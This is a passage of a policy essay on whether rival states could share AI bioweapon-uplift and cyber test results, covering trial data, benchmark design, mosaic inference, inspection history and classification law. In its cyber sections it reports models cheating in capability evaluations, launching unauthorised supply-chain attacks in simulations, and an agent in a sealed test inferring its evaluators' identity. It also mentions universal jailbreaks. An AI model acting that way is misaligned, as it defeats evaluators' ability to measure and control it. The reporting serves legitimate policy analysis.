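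The AI group usually did a little better on single tasks. In cell growing, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, a difference that narrowly missed significance (P = 0.059). Among participants who attended nearly every session, the rates for that task were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference. The AI group also got further through the procedures, with higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. In a later analysis of all five tasks combined, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

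This result does not rule out uplift. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the actual rates were so low that, by their own calculation, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success on the central tasks. The models tested were also more than a year old by late 2026, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

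### What a proxy protects and what it costs

The trial's most useful feature for an exchange between rivals may be how much of it the team could publish. Anyone can read the success criteria, the statistical plan and the analysis code. An advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts considered the risks of publication and approved it. B could check the arithmetic, confirm that the trial was too small, and repeat it with more people and newer models. So the third premise of the dilemma, that seeing the test gives away something hazardous, is largely false for weapons knowledge when the test is a proxy like this one.

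B could even check that nobody had rigged the groups. Before assigning participants, an independent statistician registered which numbers the program would use from a public source of random numbers. That source belongs to the American standards agency, the parent of CAISI, so Beijing might prefer a different one. The team also lowered the success threshold for virus production after the trial had ended, which might raise suspicion. They made the change because participants had received only small amounts of material, and they made it before anyone knew which group each result belonged to.

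The same choices that made the trial safe also limited its validity. Because the tasks were disconnected, nobody had to carry a project from beginning to end. The organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, so the trial did not measure whether AI helps people obtain them. They also simplified some of the work, especially the DNA assembly. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not show whether a novice could set up a laboratory or complete a whole project.

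These gaps don't all bias the results in the same direction. Someone who cannot finish the simplified version presumably could not finish the real one, so the low success rates are somewhat reassuring. But uplift is the difference AI makes to success, and that difference might be larger for tasks the trial left out, such as obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory or joining the separate steps into one project. It might also be smaller for the real version if the developer has removed dangerous knowledge from the model but left ordinary biology intact. B would need some reason to believe that help with the harmless version predicts help with the dangerous one.

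For questions, Li and colleagues checked this easily by comparing the public set with the 122 they had withheld. A could do the same for laboratory work by running the dangerous version once, in secret, and reporting whether the results matched. But then A would have novices trying to make a dangerous agent in a closed government laboratory, and if B found out, it would have good reason to suspect a weapons programme.

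## What a test reveals about a state's biodefence priorities

A test of entirely harmless questions can still show B what A is afraid of. The test's writers must decide which disease agents, stages of making a weapon and kinds of attacker to cover, and how many questions to give each. A government would normally base those decisions on its own threat assessment, so B could try to infer that assessment from the test. This is Bostrom's attention hazard, applied to a whole test instead of a single fact.

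### From a threat model to a question set

The Biothreat Benchmark Generation framework, which two American firms, Nemesys Insights and Frontier Design Group, published in December 2025, shows how testers decide what to test. *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I* (Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues, 2025) describes the first stage. With help from ten biosecurity experts, the team divided a bacterial attack into nine broad categories of activity, such as acquisition and production, and 27 smaller elements. The experts then listed 117 tasks that an attacker might have to complete. Seven experts and eight people with little or no technical background in biology wrote 2,991 questions that an attacker might ask while carrying out these tasks, and the team cut the list to 1,361.

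Some of the experts work or have worked for the White House science office, the FBI's weapons of mass destruction directorate or the National Intelligence Council. The framework is a private project, but a foreign analyst could reasonably read it for hints of official thinking.

The weighting partly reflected the experts' judgement about AI. Each task went to at least three question writers, or to five if the experts thought a model could help with it extensively. More writers probably meant more questions, so a field could take up more of the test because the experts expected AI to matter there, whatever they thought of the country's defences.

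In the final count, acquisition and production together have 547 questions, or 40% of the total, while the smallest category has 30. Acquisition and production also contain the most tasks, 44 of the 117, so their question count partly reflects how many steps the experts could list. B might nonetheless take it as a sign that the team worried most about those two categories. The team also excluded questions about terrorism in general, which probably reduced the number of questions about avoiding detection. That category has about 7 questions per task, against an overall average of nearly 12. A reader who didn't know about the exclusion might think the team considered detection unimportant.

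B may be able to infer from the difficulty of the questions which attackers the testers had in mind. Ackerman and colleagues expect a state to ask about advanced techniques and a small extremist cell to ask about basics. They focused particularly on low-skilled attackers, who they think are more likely to attempt an attack and have more to gain from a model's help. A government test with only advanced questions would suggest that the testers were thinking about other governments.

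Omissions are harder to interpret. The framework covers bacteria but not viruses, and chatbots but not specialised biological design software, because it is a pilot and the team plans to extend it. If A left out viruses without explanation, B would have to guess whether A considered them an unlikely threat, had a separate test for them or wanted to avoid drawing attention to them.

Ackerman, Kallenborn and colleagues (2025) turned this structure into a working test in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models II*. They collected over 7,000 candidate questions and kept 1,010, after removing duplicates and questions that could not reveal uplift because an ordinary web search could easily answer them. The final weights therefore also depend on how well search engines work in each field.

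The team withheld the ordered task list and the details of four categories, which might help an attacker, but published the number of questions in every category. It evidently regarded those numbers as harmless. That is reasonable for two firms with no vaccine stockpile to protect, but a government might decide differently.

### Working backwards from question counts

Suppose A's test has 200 questions in five categories, one with 80 questions and four with 30 each. A tells B these sizes but not the categories' names. B learns that one field makes up 40% of the test, nearly three times the share of any other, but can't tell which field it is or why it has so many questions. A's testers may fear that field most, or they may have found more steps to ask about, expected AI to help most there, or hired a specialist who wrote questions quickly.

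B may be able to fill in the name by *mosaic inference*, which means learning something secret by combining pieces of information that are harmless singly. Imagine that B can guess the five fields from public documents and starts with a 20% chance that any one of them, say field X, is the large category. B then notices that A's testing institute has been advertising for specialists in X, and judges this three times as likely if X is the large category. A talk by one of the test's authors is a second clue of the same strength, and a research contract is a third. B's odds start at 1 to 4 and triple each time:

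| Clues B has found | Odds that X is the large category | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| One | 3 to 4 | 43% |
| Two | 9 to 4 | 69% |
| Three | 27 to 4 | 87% |

The calculation assumes that the clues are independent. If the author gave the talk to attract applicants for the advertised jobs, B has counted one fact twice and should be less confident.

Even if B is 87% confident that A tests field X most, it doesn't know why. If B thinks testers favour a field because of a weakness in their country's defences about a third of the time, the chance that A favoured X for that reason is about 29%. That is too low to plan an attack around, but B's intelligence service might use it to decide where to look next.

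Withholding the question counts might not keep them secret, because readers can sometimes work them out from precise percentages. In *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III*, Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025) ran their questions through an unnamed open model and had experts rate the replies. They reported the percentage of replies in each category that passed various thresholds, but not the number of replies. For the smallest category, these percentages include 5.6, 33.3, 77.8 and 94.4. The smallest number of replies that could produce all four is 18, with 1, 6, 14 and 17 replies passing. The same method gives 29 for the next smallest category. This does no harm here, since the team had already published its question counts, but A would need to round its percentages more coarsely to hide its own.

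### Ways to hide the priorities

A could give all five categories the same number of questions. If it keeps the total at 200, each gets 40, and the large category disappears along with some of the precision that A wanted there. The standard error, a measure of how far a score is likely to stray by chance, is √(p(1 − p)/n) for a score p on n questions. At a score of 50%, it rises from about 5.6 to 7.9 percentage points in the priority category:

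| Design | Questions in the priority category | Questions in each other category | Standard error, priority category | Standard error, each other category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 200 questions | 80 | 30 | 5.6 points | 9.1 points |
| Equal, 200 questions | 40 | 40 | 7.9 points | 7.9 points |
| Equal, 400 questions | 80 | 80 | 5.6 points | 5.6 points |

The cut makes the score in one category less precise, but the other four become more precise and the overall score stays about as precise as before. A could avoid the loss by writing 80 questions for every category, but the test would be twice as long. A government with money would probably prefer the longer test.

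*Decoys* are an easier way to reach 400 questions. A writes 200 filler questions, spreads them over the four small categories and ignores them in its own analysis. But decoys can mislead B about the model as well as about A's priorities. If the model answers 80% of the real questions correctly and 20% of the decoys, A can truthfully report a score of 50%. If B knows that decoys are allowed, it has to consider whether A chose them to lower a worryingly high score. B might also mistake a decoy topic for one of A's real concerns and start its own research on it, which could leave both sides worse off.

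State A could avoid revealing which bacteria concern it, without misleading State B, by sending a test with the names left blank for B to fill in as it liked. Ackerman and colleagues keep one version of their test with placeholders for the names of all the bacteria, and another with placeholders for places as well. In one round, they filled in the names at random from three of the most dangerous bacteria. However, one of the placeholders for places stands for a US state, so even the version without place names shows that the test was written with the United States in mind.

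Many testers avoid dangerous agents and ask about milder stand-ins. Ackerman and colleagues warn that this could distort the results, because the public literature on historical warfare agents differs from the literature on ordinary bacteria, and a model may have learned more about one than the other. If so, scores on stand-ins or on the names B chose may not match the scores A cares about.

A and B could also choose the categories together, so that neither could infer the other's fears from them. *DRYLAB-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on biological design work, takes its eight risk categories from public sources, including the Biological Weapons Convention, World Health Organization guidance, two American executive orders and the EU's AI Act. The United States and China both belong to the Convention and could start with it. *ABC-Bench* (2026) recommends basing threat models partly on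 past bioterrorist attempts, many of which are publicly documented, and matching tasks to the steps of a pathway to harm. If A and B included the same number of tasks for each step, the task counts would reveal nothing about either side.

They would still have to negotiate the list, since there is no standard one to adopt. *BioVeil MATRIX* (2026) praises the Nemesys framework as an important step but describes the field's approaches as fragmented. If A kept asking to add one category or drop another, its requests could reveal its priorities. Each side would probably also keep running a private test of what it really fears, so B would not learn from a pass on the joint test how A's model had done on the private one.

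### What officials feared from biological inspections

Governments have faced this worry before, when trying to check compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. The treaty bans biological weapons but allows defensive research, which can look much like weapons work from outside.

In September 1992, Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to a programme of mutual visits after Russia said it had ended the Soviet Union's offensive work. A State Department statement posted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) mentions visits to any military biological facility "on a reciprocal basis". The three governments' joint statement, also posted by FAS, raised the possibility of cooperating on biological defence. According to Hansard, the British parliamentary record, British and American officials visited four Russian facilities in October 1993 and January 1994. Russian officials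 made return visits to Western sites in 1994, but the three governments never settled the rules for military sites and the visits stopped.

Before the visits began, a US official quoted by the Los Angeles Times (1992) dismissed a reciprocal gesture to Moscow, arguing that Russia had inherited a 20-year violation while the United States had obeyed the treaty. The official's objection concerned fairness rather than secrecy. Any concern officials had about their biodefence secrets stayed largely out of public view because the agreement required the governments to keep the information they exchanged confidential. A British minister cited that rule in Hansard (1994) when he refused to tell Parliament what the visits had revealed.

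The article *Biological Weapons Convention* quotes David Kelly, a British weapons expert who took part. He thought the agreement was "a significant achievement" because it produced evidence of Soviet violations from 1975 to 1991, but that it had "failed dramatically" because Russia never fully admitted them. So the visitors learned something important about past weapons work. The public record does not show whether either side also learned where the other's defences were weak, and the confidentiality rule would have kept any such finding secret.

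American fears are much better documented for 2001, when countries were finishing a protocol that would have added declarations and site visits to the Convention. They had argued for years over how much to reveal about biodefence. An earlier draft by the BWC Ad Hoc Group, which negotiated the protocol, left open in brackets whether each defence facility would submit a "detailed" or a "brief" declaration. The State Department's *U.S. Negotiator Testifies on Biological Weapons Convention* (2001) records that the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told Congress on 10 July that publishing extensive information about biodefence could give a proliferator or terrorist a "roadmap to exploit our vulnerabilities".

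Two weeks later Mahley rejected the draft in Geneva. In the State Department's *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), he argued that narrow declarations would let a cheating state hide work in undeclared facilities, while declarations broad enough to cover all biodefence would expose too much. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, he claimed that the least access inspectors needed was more than the United States could accept. He also warned that inspectors might infer companies' trade secrets from innocent-looking details, which is mosaic inference.

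The American case rested on doubts about inspections as well as on secrecy. Mahley said that even the most intrusive inspections physically possible would not produce useful, accurate or complete information. He did not expect any full inventory of relevant sites to be accurate or to stay complete, because the United States alone had thousands or tens of thousands of them, and they kept changing. If he was right, even a country with no secrets to protect would have had good reason to reject the protocol. Zanders, Hart and Kuhlau (2002), in *Chemical and biological weapon developments and arms control*, recalled that few countries had expected Washington to reject both the text and the negotiations. Pearson, Dando and Sims, in *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*, called the decision a "huge mistake" that rested on illogical assessments.

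### What came out in September 2001

Six weeks after the rejection, *U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits* (Miller, Engelberg and Broad, 2001) revealed some of the secrets in The New York Times. It reported that the CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb, and that the Pentagon had assembled a small germ factory from commercially available parts. Both projects used harmless substitutes for real agents. The Pentagon also planned to recreate a modified strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had described, to test whether the American vaccine worked against it.

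Administration officials told the newspaper that protecting such projects was a significant reason for rejecting the protocol. The Pentagon's spokeswoman, Victoria Clarke, denied this the same day in the U.S. Department of Defense's *News Briefing* (2001). But one of the objections she listed was that the protocol would reveal information about American biodefence. This makes her denial hard to accept as stated, though it may be true that nobody had these three projects in mind.

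Clarke said she didn't think the level of detail revealed in the newspaper report had harmed the program. As a spokeswoman, she had reason to play down any harm, and she was speaking only a few hours after the report, too soon to know. Still, her answer is some evidence that what a government is studying can become public without serious harm if the government withholds the results.

The traceable damage was to trust. Some officials in the Clinton administration had feared that outsiders would mistake the projects for a secret weapons programme, and admitted that Washington would have protested loudly if a country it distrusted had done the same. *Continued turbulence over BWC verification* (Rissanen, 2002) reported, citing diplomatic sources, that the United States had left the work out of its annual declarations under the Convention. European governments said little in public, but a European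 official told *Arms Control Today* that other countries would now find it easier to pass off suspicious work as biodefence (*International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted*). James Leonard, who had led the American delegation that negotiated the Convention, told Miller and colleagues that governments should do such research in the open. He thought disclosure was evidence of good intentions, whereas other countries would assume the worst about a secret programme once it was exposed.

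The episode also shows how hard it is for a government to judge what a rival could piece together. Miller and colleagues found that the projects were so poorly coordinated that even the White House did not know their full scope. An official approving a test summary for release can check it for mosaic inference only if someone knows what other information a rival could combine it with.

### What a rival can already find out

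B can learn a good deal about A's priorities without seeing any test. The US government publishes a list of "select agents", the pathogens and toxins it regulates most strictly, and China publishes a catalogue of human pathogens sorted by hazard. Contracts for vaccines and drugs are often public too. If A's test covers the agents on its public list roughly in proportion to its spending on them, B learns almost nothing new from the coverage.

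But a list of agents or a contract does not show how well A could cope with those agents. In 2001 anyone could learn that American soldiers were receiving an anthrax vaccine and that Russian scientists had published an account of the modified strain in 1997. Neither the public nor the Pentagon knew whether the vaccine would protect against that strain, which was why the Pentagon wanted the experiment. An enemy could have exploited that uncertainty.

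B learns more from the test by comparing it with the contracts. If A tests a field heavily and also buys vaccines for it, the field is probably an old worry that A has dealt with. If A tests a field heavily but appears to have bought nothing for it, the field could be a gap in A's defences. It could also be a field where no vaccine is possible, where the purchases are secret, or where A expects AI to be unusually helpful. This ambiguity makes an uplift test a poorer guide to A's weaknesses than the anthrax experiment would have been, since the experiment's sole purpose was to look for a weakness.

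A rival government would gain more from finding a gap in A's defences than a terrorist group would. Ackerman and colleagues expect a small group to be dangerous mainly if it can obtain and use any agent at all, so it has little freedom to choose one that the target is poorly defended against. A government with a secret programme could choose such an agent. It could also take its time, because closing the gap with a new vaccine usually takes years, even though A can replace a leaked question set within months.

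## What results reveal about frontier AI capabilities

B may care less about A's biodefence than about A's models, because the two states are competing in AI and B can learn about A's technology from uplift test results. *Competitive intelligence* here means what a rival learns about the sender's models, methods and weaknesses. An exchange can reveal it through four kinds of information: the scores of unreleased models, elicitation methods, scores with safeguards switched off, and known ways in which safeguards fail.

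*Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) describes two dangers in unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts. *Proliferation* is the spread of knowledge about how to build AI with more offensive or dual-use ability. *Unintended capabilities disclosure* is the release, against a government's wishes, of information about how capable its AI already is. A rival that knows this can prepare countermeasures, attack where the other side is weak, or act more boldly because it is less uncertain.

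Disclosure can also calm a rival, since security agencies tend to assume the worst and a true score might correct an exaggerated fear. Guest and Williams cite two formal models of AI races that differ on the overall effect of disclosure. In one, more disclosure makes the race more dangerous, while in the other it does so only when a small lead greatly improves a competitor's chance of winning.

### Scores of unreleased models

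A score tells B most if B can run the same questions on its own models. CAISI (2026) compares models with a formula from educational testing:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = θ − δ

Here p is the chance that a model solves a task, θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. When two models attempt the same task, the difficulty cancels out and only the difference in ability remains. CAISI converts ability into a rating on which 200 extra points triple the odds of success.

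A single test score from A could let B estimate how many months it is behind. Suppose B's best model answers 50% of the questions on a test, and A reports 90% for a model it has not released. The odds of a correct answer are 1 to 1 for B's model and 9 to 1 for A's, a ninefold difference, which is about 400 points on the scale CAISI uses to rate models. CAISI rated OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260 and the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800, and judged DeepSeek's model about level with GPT-5, which was then eight months old. American models had therefore gained about 460 points in eight months, and at that pace a 400-point lead is about seven months. The estimate is rough, because questions vary in difficulty and models may improve faster in one field than in another.

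Withholding the test questions would protect State A's lead but, as usual, make its results less credible, because State B could not tell whether high scores came from a highly capable model or an easy test.

If state A plans to release a model, sharing its test score six weeks before release, for example, gives state B only six weeks' notice of the model's capabilities. Sharing the score matters more if A plans to keep the model for its own agencies, and B might not know which A plans to do.

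A state can reveal information about its AI capabilities before it reports any score. Guest and Williams point out that if a developer starts red-teaming for a particular danger, a rival may conclude that the developer's models have become good enough to need the test. Participants who keep stressing AI-designed bioweapons could create the same impression, rightly or wrongly.

### Elicitation methods

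A technique that draws out a model's best performance in a test often improves the model in ordinary use too. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) gives the example of telling a model to "think step by step". This instruction improved results on many tasks, and some developers now include it in their models' standing instructions. If one state explained a better technique of this kind, its rival could apply it to its own models the same day.

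Even the size of A's test budget would show B how much computing power it takes to get A's results. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that letting an AI agent use more computing power per task changed its measured ability, the difficulty of the tasks it could solve and the apparent speed of progress.

Much ordinary testing practice is already public, however. CAISI said it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro with a standard agent from Inspect, AISI's free testing software, and published the budget for each type of task. A would want to protect whatever its testers do beyond this. Guest and Williams add that some testing advice applies only to models above a certain level of ability, so offering it implies that the tester has such a model.

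They also suggest that State A may want secrecy because it prefers State B to be bad at measuring the offensive abilities of B's own models. A government that doesn't know what its weapon can do will find it harder to make plans that rely on it. Bucknall and colleagues similarly worry that a graded test of a dangerous ability would guide anyone trying to build that ability into a model.

Of the four channels, elicitation is the hardest to handle when A reports a no-uplift finding. The test's miss rate depends on the elicitation methods, so A cannot leave them out and expect B to believe the result.

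### Scores with safeguards switched off

Testers often switch off the filters around a model, because otherwise they would be measuring the filters. A score with safeguards on shows what an ordinary customer can get from the model, while a score with safeguards off shows what someone could get by defeating the safeguards or stealing the model, and what A's own military or intelligence agencies might have.

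B has good reason to ask for the score with safeguards off, because if the model gives no uplift even then, B doesn't have to trust the safeguards. But comparing the scores with and without safeguards also shows B how much A depends on them. If the model solves 80% of the tasks with safeguards off and 5% with them on, B learns that nearly all the protection comes from the safeguards and that defeating them would be worth a lot of effort.

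Governments have already published some results from tests run with safeguards disabled, and Beijing can read them. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes scores for closed American models, which the two institutes tested with system-level safeguards disabled to measure their full ability.

### Ways in which safeguards fail

A thorough test report would also list the methods that got past A's safeguards. Unlike scores, these methods would let a reader misuse the model. B's hackers could use them against A's public products, and so could a terrorist group if the list leaked.

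A can reduce the harm by fixing each fault before reporting it, as software companies do. This works less well when the fault is general. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique for producing *universal jailbreaks*, inputs that get past a model's safeguards on many different requests, and said it worked against the best-defended systems. The technique's existence is now public, but the details of what currently works on a given model are still worth protecting.

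The United States has more to lose than China from sharing test results on safeguards, because American developers depend much more on safeguards that they control and can update. Anyone can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model, so disclosing flaws in those safeguards adds little risk. The joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations.

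### Why tests are harder to share than other safety work

Bucknall and colleagues compare four areas in which rivals might cooperate on AI safety: verification research, protocols, shared infrastructure and evaluation. Verification research develops ways to confirm claims about AI systems, and protocols are agreed procedures and best practices. For each area, the paper assesses the risk that cooperation could advance AI capabilities everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose secrets about other strategic technologies, or give someone an opening to do harm. The table gives their view of the three areas closest to an exchange of test results.

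| Risk | Verification research | Protocols | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advances AI everywhere | Unlikely in most cases | Unlikely for established practice | Unlikely directly, though developers may chase a hard test |
| Helps a rival catch up | Avoidable if both sides already know the claims they are checking | Minimal where both sides share the knowledge | Elicitation methods carry over, and a graded test can guide development |
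| Exposes other secrets | May reveal chips or data-centre security | Avoidable by choice of topic | High for subjects such as offensive cyber operations |
| Gives an opening for harm | A partner could hide a backdoor in the shared tool | Little direct risk, though states may bend standards to suit themselves | Joint tests may require access to models and testing systems |

They consider verification research and protocols less challenging than evaluation, mainly because an evaluation uncovers new facts about a model, while verification usually confirms an existing claim and a protocol records what the participants already know. Developers can also build verification tools in the open and pay outsiders to find hidden backdoors, which is hard to do with a secret weapons test.

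This is expert judgement rather than measurement, and it concerns joint research. Sending a rival a finished result exposes less, because the rival gets no access to the sender's models or computers. Joint testing can expose more than the participants intend. In April 2026, AISI reported that an AI agent in one of its sealed test environments had identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of its research.

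Bucknall and colleagues suggest that rivals start cooperating on evaluation with less sensitive subjects, such as whether models produce false or biased content. That might build useful habits between the two sides, but B would not learn whether A's model helps people make weapons.

Guest and Williams make a similar distinction within safety testing, between *offensive* abilities, such as knowledge of how to build a bioweapon, and *evasive* abilities, which would help an AI system escape human control. They consider methods for testing evasion safer to discuss because a rival has little use for a model that evades its own operators. They still see some risk, because some of the same methods help developers build better agents.

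Weapons uplift falls on the offensive side, so the participants can discuss only how a test is organised. Guest and Williams list several topics that experts could discuss using public information: how much access an auditor should have, how to reward auditors for rigour, what developers have learned from running dangerous-capability tests, and which "red lines" no developer should cross. Answers to the first two would help B judge the quality of A's testing system, but would not reveal the miss rate of a particular test.

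### Cyber tests as the hard case

A government with its own virologists gains little from a model that helps beginners in virology, but it can immediately run many copies of one that breaks into computer networks. A cyber score therefore indicates both how much the model would help criminals and how strong State A's own cyber forces might be.

If state A sends state B a high score as a warning about criminals, B may read it as a threat. A low score reassures B about criminals but also suggests that A's automated attacks are weak. Explaining what the score means for A's own safety is worse still, because it could reveal details of A's digital infrastructure. Bucknall and colleagues note that estimating the danger to a country's digital infrastructure may require detailed knowledge of it.

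Governments have published more on cyber than on any other field. AISI said that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, showed some of the largest jumps in cyber ability it had seen since it began testing. According to Digital Today, GPT-5.5 solved 71.4% of AISI's hardest set of cyber tasks and Mythos solved 68.6%. One task that might take a human expert 12 hours took GPT-5.5 under 11 minutes.

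AISI also uses *cyber ranges*, simulated networks that a model has to attack from beginning to end. One of them, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network. Completing it requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GPT-5.5 completed it in two of ten attempts. At that point, no model had solved "Cooling Tower", which simulates an industrial control system. By August, the most capable models were completing The Last Ones in six or seven of ten attempts.

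These figures are a limited guide to real attacks. The ranges have no active defenders, and setting off alarms carries no penalty. AISI also found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so a reader who sees only the score can't be sure how the model achieved it.

AISI has also published unflattering findings about how models behave. In September it reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Such attacks reach a target through software it relies on. A month later AISI published an inquiry into why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued an unauthorised supply-chain attack.

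### What each side already knows

American evaluators have learned a lot about Chinese models without asking Beijing for anything. CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking after its release in November 2025 and found that it was the most capable Chinese model at the time, but less capable than the leading American ones. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro the following spring. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and CAISI and AISI published their joint assessment a week later, before Moonshot's promised deadline for releasing the weights.

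The joint assessment covered The Last Ones and ExploitBench, a public test with 41 tasks in which a model has to turn a known software flaw into a working attack:

| Models | ExploitBench tasks with full control of the target | Average step reached in The Last Ones, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Leading American models | 20 of 41 | 28.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 0 of 41 | 17 |
| GLM-5.2, an earlier Chinese model | 0 of 41 | 11 |

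Kimi K3 completed the whole range once in ten attempts. In a separate comparison, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind the best closed models. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. It thought it had probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it made no special effort to draw out their best performance.

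A Chinese report on Kimi K3's cyber skills would have saved the two institutes only about a week. However, the institutes' results were preliminary, and the hosting arrangements limited which tests they could run.

Washington might not have believed such a report anyway. DeepSeek's own figures put V4 Pro roughly level with American models released two months earlier, while CAISI put it eight months behind. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's score on one science test, and the disagreement came largely from which tests each side had used. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance, including two that DeepSeek could not have trained on. A sender can thus report every score honestly and still make its model look more capable than it is by choosing the tests. A sender reporting a no-uplift finding would instead be tempted to choose tests that the model does badly on.

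An exchange could add more in biology. CAISI's eight-month estimate is an average over five fields, and DeepSeek's model was much closer to the leaders in science than in hacking. It scored 74% on FrontierScience, a test of expert-level scientific reasoning, against 79% for GPT-5.5 and 72% for Anthropic's Opus 4.6. On CAISI's cyber test, the three models scored 32%, 71% and 46%. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its cyber results, and these scores support the warning. Neither FrontierScience nor CAISI's other published tests of the model measure weapons uplift, so a Chinese result on weapons uplift would be new to Washington.

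China cannot download the leading American models, but it can read the published British and American cyber test results. These include AISI's results for Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had restricted to selected partners. China knows less about unreleased American models, how they perform in biology without safeguards, and the flaws in their current safeguards. It would learn the most from an exchange in these areas, which the United States has the most reason to protect.

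### Insight into a rival, or help for a follower

Some former American officials think talks would benefit Washington by revealing China's progress and weaknesses. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes Jeannette Chu, an export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010. She said that talking to Chinese officials is "how we get visibility into where China is going", including its successes and failures. She also asked whether Americans wanted to cut themselves off from understanding China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it".

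Chu was defending dialogue in general, not an exchange of test results. Beijing could also use her argument to justify saying as little as possible. If each side comes mainly to find the other's weaknesses, both will send their most cautious people with their least interesting results.

The opposite worry is that the leading state will help its rival catch up. The September dispute over Chinese firms' distillation of American models made that worry much harder for an American official to dismiss. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) said that six firms (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) had extracted billions of tokens, the short pieces of text that models process, since at least late 2024. It described distillation as the core of the companies' strategy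 and alleged that Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on significant amounts of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) quotes Nick Andersen, acting director of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, as saying the campaigns "threaten to close the gap in advancements made by American companies".

Liu Chang, a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy, denied the US charge that Alibaba and DeepSeek had "systematically" siphoned AI models, calling it a "deliberate attack on China's development and progress in the AI industry" (Shepard, 2026). In Lim and Kok's report, the consultant George Chen said that China sees America's zero-sum thinking as the main problem.

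The advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025. This error may be careless drafting rather than a false accusation. Distillation is a standard technique, and Chinese companies are not the only ones to have used it on a competitor. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* (2026) reports that Elon Musk admitted in court to using OpenAI's output to train models at his company xAI.

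If the accusation is true, it weakens the case for hiding the scores of released American models, because companies that sent those models millions of requests could also have tested them extensively, at least with the safeguards on. Those companies also couldn't train a model on a score such as 71%.

Transcripts from cyber ranges, however, can be very long. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens for each attempt at The Last Ones, so ten attempts could reach a billion, the scale the agencies complained about. Most of those tokens are probably the model rereading its earlier work. The new text would be much shorter, but it would still be a detailed record of a leading model planning and carrying out a long task.

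Transcripts from tests run with safeguards off would also contain material that a developer distilling a rival's model cannot easily get from the public version. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested in its headline that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 is weak at cyber exploits. A plausible reason is that the public versions of American models refuse many such requests, so a model trained on their replies learns little about the tasks they refuse. If so, cyber transcripts recorded without safeguards would help a trailing developer in the area where it is furthest behind.

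Bucknall and colleagues recall that in the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Both countries wanted to avoid an accidental explosion, and the early devices were simple enough for American officials to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons.

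## Classification, need-to-know and export-control law

Before sending Beijing a test result, even one they judged to be as harmless as those early devices, American officials would have to check whether it was classified, whether it contained nuclear weapons data and whether sending it counted as an export. Chinese officials would have to make similar checks before replying. Most of the relevant rules predate modern AI, and neither government appears to have published guidance on how they apply to uplift tests, so some of the answers below are educated guesses.

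### How a test result becomes secret

The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) still governs most American secrets. An official with the authority to classify information may do so only if the government owns, produced, commissioned or controls it, its subject falls into one of eight categories, and the official can identify or describe the damage a leak would do to national security. One category is the development, production or use of weapons of mass destruction, which covers most uplift tests.

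The ownership condition matters because developers do most of the testing. The government generally can't classify the results under this order if a developer writes its own virology questions and runs them on its own model, but it can if CAISI runs the test or pays a contractor to write it.

Officials mark information Confidential if they expect a leak to damage national security, Secret if they expect serious damage, and Top Secret if they expect exceptionally grave damage. If they have significant doubt about the level, they must choose the lower one, and if they have significant doubt about whether to classify the information at all, they must leave it unclassified.

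Suppose an agency writes 200 biology questions, marks them Secret and finds that a model scores 71%. Anyone who summarises classified material has to give the summary the same marking, but the score may not contain any of the secret content. The agency can decide in advance whether the score is secret by issuing a classification guide, which lists the parts of a subject that are secret. The guide could make the questions Secret and the score unclassified. Without a guide, a cautious official will probably mark the score Secret as well.

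The order also addresses mosaic inference by allowing an agency to classify a collection of unclassified items if together they reveal something worth classifying that no single item reveals. The number of questions in each category of a biodefence test is a plausible example.

An agency may not classify information to conceal an error or prevent embarrassment, so it could not lawfully classify a test just because the test was amateurish. State B cannot check whether State A's officials followed this rule.

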